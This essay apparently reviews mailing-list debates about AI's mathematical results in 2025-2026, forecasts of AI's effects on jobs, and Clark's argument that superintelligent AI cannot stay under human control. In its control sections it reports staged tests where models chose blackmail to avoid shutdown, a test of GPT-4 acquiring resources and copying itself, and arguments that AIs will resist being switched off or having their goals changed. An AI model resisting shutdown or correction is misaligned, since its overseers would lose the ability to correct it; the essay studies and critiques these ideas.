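Many early AI solutions to the open questions left by Paul Erdős turned out to be less original than they looked, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Then in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. MAA's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* said the model had used strategies that mathematicians had already explored, and had persisted in assuming that Erdős was wrong. These accounts are compatible, because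 the model reached a new solution with existing methods, as people do in most good mathematics.

Larger results followed in the autumn:

- **Navier-Stokes, September.** OpenAI's model proved that the equations for the motion of fluids break down. This was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that anyone had solved. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of them.
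- **Local smoothing, October.** This conjecture of 1991 says, roughly, that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved it in all of them. The key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*.
- **The Riemann hypothesis, November.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of this conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports.
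- **Invariant subspaces, December.** An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must keep some smaller closed subspace within itself. Claude constructed one that does not. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and three separate checkers accepted it.

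The comparison to a student with a library book does not fit these results, because no book contained the proofs. The results meet the part of PGC's threshold that requires original solutions to problems outside the training data. The invariant subspace result also nearly meets the requirement of independence, since Anthropic credits the proof to its model and says that its researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation.

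They do not meet the whole threshold. PGC asked for "unspecified environments", and a conjecture is about as well specified as a task can be. Companies also seldom list their failures alongside the successes they announce. To account for failures too, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AIs the same 68 problems, all still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Some AI records also involve no new idea. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the record-breaking elliptic curves that people found with AI in 2026 rely on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

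Clark forecast much of this in December 2025, when Lawrence Crowell, a list member who used several AIs in his own research, said they had the creative imagination of a toaster and offered no leaps beyond known mathematics. In *AI Mathematicians*, Clark (2025) replied by citing Grigori Perelman, who won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1982 and later proved the Poincaré conjecture, a Millennium problem. Clark expected AI to follow a similar path, but faster. Perelman took about twenty years to get from his medal to the proof, while AI went from its first Olympiad gold to Navier-Stokes in fourteen months.

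### Who asks the questions

By June 2026 the argument had moved to the other half of PGC's threshold. In *Mathematicians will soon be out of a job*, Clark (2026) reported that a Google system had solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, for a few hundred dollars each. Tomasz Rola asked how many problems the system had formulated. He proposed giving an AI only what people knew in 1930 and seeing whether it would invent the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. The test is well designed because the AI could not have memorised the answer.

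Clark said that Rola should have written "prove" instead of "formulated". Meeker explained that formulating was what Erdős had done 353 times. Quentin Anciaux, who was sure that AI would pose new problems one day, told Clark he was dodging the argument.

Clark then made two points that do bear on it. The first was that Andrew Wiles became famous for answering Fermat's question, not for asking one. The second was that few mathematicians had asked an AI for new problems, because they had plenty of old ones. The Wiles example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only posing problems counts as mathematics. It gives weaker support to the title of Clark's thread, since a replacement for mathematicians would have to do everything they do. Clark also suggested that asking questions is easier than answering them, and compared this to the belief that P ≠ NP. But that conjecture is that finding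 a solution can be much harder than checking one, not that it is harder than thinking of a good question.

Clark was probably right that people mostly asked AI for answers. In First Proof, a challenge held that February, entrants had a week to get their AI models to solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but improved a longstanding bound on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Nobody had asked Claude to work on that problem, but the problem was not new. People had also posed all the famous problems behind that autumn's proofs.

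An exchange from 2024 may explain why answers came first. Resch said that creativity needs only a way to generate many variations and a way to evaluate them. PGC objected that the word "evaluation" hid the difficulty, because someone has to do the judging and may need experience and taste. Proofs are easy to judge because a program can check them, but no program can check whether a question is worth asking.

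### The wagers and the jobs

On 24 June 2024 Clark offered PGC two bets, each to run for less than three years. PGC declined, saying he would prefer to discuss data and did not know how far these systems could go.

The first was that an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, equivalent to solving five of the six problems perfectly, according to the announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* records that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Google's system got the same score, and both reached the gold-medal standard. Clark noted with some satisfaction that the betting markets had not expected it.

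Whether Clark won depends on what "win" means. Dozens of students get gold each year, and several had full marks in 2025, so neither AI would have come first. If a gold medal is enough, he won with almost two years to spare. That is the natural reading, because gold was the goal AI researchers had set themselves. In December 2025 Clark reported a result closer to outright victory in a different contest. He said that DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, had scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam exam for undergraduates, where the best of 3,988 human entrants scored 90.

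Clark's second bet was that AI taking people's jobs would be the main political issue in every major country. It runs until June 2027, and he loses if even one major country has a different main issue. Ten days before offering it, he had gone further, predicting that in about a year illegal immigration and similar issues would seem trivial beside AI. In December 2025, about halfway through the bet, he complained that people still got "hot and bothered" over illegal immigration and deficit spending, so by his own account the one-year forecast had failed and the bet was not going well.

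The forecasts about jobs are harder to judge. PGC did not expect engineers, AI researchers or IT departments to lose their jobs in the short to medium term, because their work depends on experience and intuition. Clark thought they would lose their jobs first and nursing home orderlies last. He pointed out that people had said the same about intuition in chess before 1997. That is a fair reason to be wary of such arguments, but Clark gave no date for his forecast, so nothing has yet proved it wrong.

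Early evidence about mathematicians' jobs did not support the title of Clark's 2026 thread. Quanta Magazine found that some mathematicians were leaving universities that spring for OpenAI, Google and AI start-ups, the companies whose systems were supposed to replace them. Alpöge worked for Anthropic. PGC had said that everyone could make fun of his posts if all these jobs disappeared quickly. Two and a half years later the jobs had not disappeared, although AI had become far better at the work than PGC had expected.

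## Why Clark thinks people cannot keep control of superintelligent AI

Clark expects people to lose control of AI once it becomes much more intelligent than they are. He gave his main reason on 16 March 2023, while arguing with Menezes about whether OpenAI's safety testing was serious.

### The test of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, test an early version. Clark quoted OpenAI's account of the test, in which the testers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account with a language model provider, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust, and they found that it could not. But Clark pointed out that the testers never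 had the final version, which OpenAI said had improved in ways relevant to some of the earlier model's failures.

Menezes called all this marketing. He said that AI alignment was a fashionable topic that attracted grant money, and that nobody outside OpenAI had the model, only an interface to it. Clark answered that the admission came from a footnote deep in a 98-page technical paper, and that teaching the public to fear a product is a strange way to sell it. The footnote is a fair point, but fear can also advertise a product's power. Access to the model matters less than Menezes suggested, because the program in the test needed only a customer's account, though OpenAI could still have closed that account.

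Menezes had also said that language models cannot maintain long-term goals. Clark replied that no intelligence of any kind can maintain a fixed one.

### The boredom argument

His reasoning has five steps:

1. Some true statements have no proof. Nobody will find a counterexample, because they are true, and no finite number of steps leads to them from the axioms.
2. Turing proved that no general method can tell in advance which statements these are.
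3. A mind that never got bored would work forever on the first such statement it tried to settle, and sooner or later it would meet one.
4. So no workable mind has a fixed top goal, an aim that always outranks every other and never changes. Clark says that people don't have one, and that even staying alive does not qualify.
5. A friendly AI, designed to stay benevolent towards humans however capable it becomes, would need such a goal, because it must always put human well-being above its own. So nobody will succeed in building one.

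Clark calls friendly AI "slave AI". The Extropians had used the word "slave" long before. In *benevolent or disinterested AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) quotes a member who equated a benevolent class of AI with a slave class. Clark wondered how many nanoseconds an AI would take to get bored with putting people first. He asked Menezes how long it would take him to get bored with sacrificing everything to make a sea slug happy.

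Clark first made the argument as advice to designers. In *Objective morality*, Clark (1999) imagined a moralist who builds an AI and makes it investigate, before anything else, whether objective morality exists. If the answer is true but unprovable, the machine will never stop, so Clark thought it unwise to hardwire an AI to work on any problem until it finds an answer. In *The mathematics of effective perfection*, Clark (2000) told Yudkowsky that a mind might work for eternity on the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) without learning that the task was hopeless.

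Neither post mentions boredom or says that friendly AI is impossible. By 2023 Clark had turned a sensible warning about one bad design into a claim about every possible mind. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion about rigid laws for different reasons. *Asimov Laws* (Finlayson, 1999) quotes a summary of Yudkowsky's view that nobody could build absolute laws into a reasonably intelligent AI, partly because they would need further code to stop the AI from changing the laws.

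### Whether the conclusion follows

The first two steps are roughly right. In his 1936 proof, Turing supposed that some program H can always determine whether a given program will stop. One could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so no such H exists.

This rules out a method that works for every program, but many hopeless tasks are easy to recognise. One of Clark's own examples is finding the last digit of π. The decimals of π never end because it is irrational, so a mind that knows this can drop the task without getting bored.

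The third step assumes that the mind works on one thing at a time. Suppose instead that an agent has an endless list of tasks that serve its top goal, and that in round $n$ it spends $n$ steps on each of the first $n$ tasks. If the first task is hopeless, its share of all the work after $N$ rounds is

$$\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} n}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} n^2} = \frac{N(N+1)/2}{N(N+1)(2N+1)/6} = \frac{3}{2N+1}$$

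After 100 rounds, the hopeless task has used 5,050 of 338,350 steps, or 1.5%, and its share keeps falling. The agent eventually finishes every task that can be finished. If the task in place $k$ needs $s$ steps, the agent completes it by round $k$ or round $s$, whichever is later, even if it restarts the task every round. The agent never gets stuck, even though its top goal never changes. Computer scientists call this method dovetailing.

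Putting human well-being first is a standard for choosing between actions, and an agent can keep applying it without ever reaching a final answer. For example, an AI can give up on one approach to curing a disease and still care about the patients. Clark could object that the top goal might itself be the hopeless task. He was right to warn in 1999 that an agent built only to prove an unprovable statement would run forever and achieve nothing, but that goal, unlike human well-being, requires a final answer.

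Clark had heard this objection years earlier on SL4, another mailing list about AI. In *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, Powell (2009) told him that a mind that kept repeating a failed approach "isn't a 'fixed goal mind', it's a moron." Powell said that boredom is only one way of noticing that progress has stopped and trying something else, and that a separate part of the program could do the same job.

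Powell's other objection was less successful. Turing's result assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with $N$ possible states must repeat one within $N+1$ steps, and if it takes no outside input, a repeated state means it is in a loop. Powell thought this check would be practical for small pieces of code, but he had counted the states of the memory as the square of the number of bits. The correct number is 2 to the power of the number of bits, so a single kilobyte has about $10^{2466}$ states. Clark was therefore right that finite memory does not remove the difficulty in practice, although he was wrong about what it implies for goals.

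The sea slug comparison does not fix the argument. A person would tire of serving a sea slug because people already want other things. An AI would tire of serving people only if it also wanted something else, and Clark has to show that it would. People's lack of a permanent top goal is evidence about minds that evolved, and it may not apply to minds that engineers design.

### Whether an AI would keep its goals

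The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that agents will tend to protect their goals. An agent has a reason to resist changes to its final goal, because it would then work for something else in the future, which is a worse outcome by the goal it has now. This view is hardly more comforting than Clark's, because an agent would defend a badly chosen goal as stubbornly as a good one. But Bostrom thinks the hard part is giving the AI the right goal to begin with, while Clark thinks that even the right goal would not last.

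Resch sided with Clark in July 2024, in a thread Clark had started about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He told PGC that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's initial programming. He had used this idea to argue that people need not worry about a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips.

In the same post, however, Resch defended AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which is far too demanding to run in practice. He said that AIXI accepts any goal that someone can define and pursues it with the greatest chance of success. If AIXI counts as generally intelligent, then a general intelligence can have a fixed goal, such as making paper clips. The ability Resch hopes for is also a risk, since an AI that can reason its way out of making paper clips might abandon kindness the same way.

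Developers may not rely on a single rigid goal. OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, combines several principles with firm limits set by the company. Clark might call these limits a top goal under another name, but they are not a problem that an AI must finish before doing anything else.

A list of principles describes what a company wants, but training may produce something different. In November 2024 Clark posted a good example of this, long extracts from a 2023 conversation between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot called itself Sydney, listed destructive fantasies and told Roose that it loved him. Microsoft's chief technology officer said he did not know why it had said these things.

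Clark then said he was "quite certain" that companies had since stopped their models from saying such things but not from thinking them, though he could not have known that. Still, if a company cannot explain what its product does, that is a better reason to doubt its control over the product than Turing's proof is.

### The argument about switching off

*When will the singularity happen?* (Clark, November 2025) collected forecasts by the heads of AI companies. Meeker replied that having information and drawing inferences from it is different from having motives. He said he asked ChatGPT questions because it knew more than he did, but that this did not mean it had children it cared about, or even cared about its own health.

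Clark asked why, in that case, an AI had resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. In 2025 researchers saw models choose blackmail when threatened with replacement or shutdown, but these were staged tests with fictional people, designed to leave the model few other options. They show that such behaviour is possible, but don't measure how common it would be in ordinary use.

Clark also asked why Meeker thought emotion was harder to produce than intelligence. Meeker did not think so. He knew how evolution had produced emotion and wanted to know where an AI would get it. Members of the extropy-chat list had discussed a related view of Clark's in 2007, that emotion evolved before intelligence. A B (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, replied that intelligence must have come first, since even an insect has some.

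Clark answered that evolution gave people general tendencies with many exceptions, and that the weights of a neural network work the same way. Once a network is large and complicated enough, he said, it is reasonable to say that it did something because it wanted to. He then called it a confirmed fact that every AI has motivation, arguing that AIs act in ways that are not random, so something must have motivated those actions.

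This confuses a cause with a motive. A thermostat does not switch on the heating at random, yet Clark himself used it in 2024 as an example of something nobody should call intelligent. Meeker said that the cause was a person's query, so any motive the AI had was "only derivative". Clark replied that Meeker's own email was derivative in the same sense, because Clark had prompted it. That is a good reply, but Meeker would still have appetites if nobody wrote to him. Whether training leaves a model with anything similar depends on the model, and the fact that it acts does not settle the question.

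Meeker's example of an AI doing nothing was ChatGPT after it had finished an answer. Clark said that it was probably still thinking about the answer, as a person would, and cited "Inference Time Learning", in which a network's weights change while it is in use. Researchers have built systems that do this, but Mazer's 2022 point that nothing runs between messages was still true of ordinary chatbots. Even a reasoning model does its extra work before it answers. A developer could choose to build a system that keeps working afterward.

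Meeker asked why an AI would care about being switched off, since it has not died and may be able to do what it wanted later. Clark answered that people choose when to sleep, whereas an AI has no control over when it is switched off and no guarantee that anyone will switch it on again. He asked whether Meeker would mind waking up in 2125 after a century in liquid nitrogen. Clark's reply is strong if the AI has plans that depend on its being on, but it does not apply to an AI with no plans beyond the current task.

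A week later Keith Henson forwarded to Extropolis an essay by Eric Drexler, who is best known for his work on nanotechnology. It bears on Meeker's question about where an AI would get its motives. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) points out that evolution kept only organisms that survived and reproduced, so a drive to survive underlies everything else about them. Training keeps the weights that do best on tasks, and the system's survival is not part of the score. Drexler accepts that a model may still act as if it wanted to live, because it has learned from text by people who do, but he thinks developers can change such habits more easily than a basic drive.

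Clark was surprised that Drexler still argued this way after the blackmail cases. Drexler had allowed for such behaviour, so the cases do not refute him, but they show why his distinction may not reassure someone being blackmailed.

In that reply Clark wrote that no goal is sacrosanct, "not survival, not even happiness", and also that an AI would take steps to avoid being turned off. Both claims can be true if a mind usually wants to keep running in order to carry out its current plans, and can stop wanting to when those plans change. But Clark had told Meeker that intelligent minds, electronic or biological, do not want outsiders to have the power to turn them off. If every tendency has exceptions, this one should too, and a developer could try to build an AI that is an exception.

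Clark expects an AI to resist being switched off because it can't achieve its aims if it is off, which is also the reason Omohundro and Bostrom give. By the same reasoning, an AI would resist having its aims changed, since it can't achieve its current aims if someone changes them. Clark rejects this second conclusion, and his only argument for treating the two cases differently is the one about boredom.

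### How soon

Clark and Standish agree that a singularity is coming, but since April 2023 they have disagreed about when. When another member, Stathis Papaioannou, asked why there should be a long gap between human-level AI and the singularity, Clark said he had no very good answer and therefore did not expect a long gap.

Standish did have an answer. He expected progress to stay exponential until AI could improve itself, and only then to become hyperbolic. If capability $x$ grows at a rate proportional to itself, it follows $x_0e^{kt}$, which is always finite. If the rate is proportional to $x^2$, then

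$$x(t)=\frac{x_0}{1-kx_0t}$$

which becomes infinite at $t=1/(kx_0)$. Nothing physical can do that, but it is the kind of runaway growth Standish means by a singularity.

He thought machines also had to become 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy-efficient before they could take over the world. That takes 13 to 17 doublings, or about 20 to 33 years if efficiency doubles every 18 months to two years. Clark cited a new Nvidia chip that would cut the power needed for one AI system from 35 megawatts to 5, but Standish noted that this was only a sevenfold improvement. Clark argued more persuasively that mathematics and software need no experiments, so AI could advance in both as fast as its intelligence grew. This supports an early date for superhuman software, but not for the more efficient hardware.

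In April 2025 Clark recommended *AI 2027* and thought its forecast was probably right. *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027 and a superintelligent one by late 2027 or early 2028. A year later Clark reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date for the singularity, but added that they had done so before Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public as too dangerous. Standish still expected the singularity to be at least a decade away, perhaps two. He believed general AI already existed, but said a singularity also required AI to run companies such as the chipmakers Intel and TSMC.

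Standish suspected that people were confusing general AI with the singularity, and Clark did so in a post of November 2025. He compared Kurzweil's date for the singularity with statements by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk about when AI will be smarter than people. He also said Kurzweil had recently changed his date from 2045 to 2039, but Kurzweil's 2024 book still gives 2045. In April 2026 Standish said Kurzweil's original date was 19 years away, which is 2045, and Clark agreed without mentioning 2039.

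### What Clark expects, and what people could do

In November 2024 Clark told the list member Alan Grayson that humans would no longer be "calling the shots" and that he could not say what an AI of 2028 or 2029 would do with them. He said it might decide they were more trouble than they were worth or, with luck, think they were cute and keep them as pets. The idea of humans as pets was already familiar when Bailey (2007) reported on a conference about the singularity in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* Clark considers human extinction possible but not inevitable, and says the AI will decide.

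Clark has little hope for regulation. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), he posted a letter he had sent to *Science* about an article that, as he read it, recommended stopping nearly all work on better AI. He argued that if one country stopped, the research would move to another. Giulio Prisco made a similar point that November, when Anthropic called for legislation: "If AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI." These objections are reasonable against a ban by a single country, but much weaker against an international agreement or rules that require testing and leave research legal.

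Clark also argued in the letter that because nobody can predict whether a simple program that searches for a counterexample to the Goldbach conjecture will ever stop, nobody will be able to predict how a superintelligent computer will treat people. He wrote, "All we can do is hope for the best." Turing's theorem rules out a method that predicts whether any given program will stop, but engineers can choose to build programs whose behaviour they can check, and they regularly prove things about particular programs. Nobody can yet do this for a whole language model, so Clark's worry is reasonable today, but Turing's theorem does not show that it always will be.

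In October 2025 Clark said he agreed with "pretty much" everything in Goertzel's rebuttal of Yudkowsky and Soares. Goertzel conceded that nobody can be certain AI won't cause human extinction, but saw no good reason to conclude from this that "everybody dies". He objected in particular to the argument that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. He said people won't choose at random, but will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values. Goertzel (2010) had rejected much the same argument in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

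Clark can easily accept the first part, since he also thinks extinction is possible but uncertain. The second part fits his views less well, because Goertzel relies on people's ability to shape how AI develops, while Clark had written that they can only hope. The two positions are compatible if an AI's first values work like the tendencies that evolution gave people, which are neither fixed nor easily lost. But then the choice of those values matters a great deal, even if the AI makes the later decisions. In the same post Clark praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 for having the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour, which suggests that developers' choices already make some difference.
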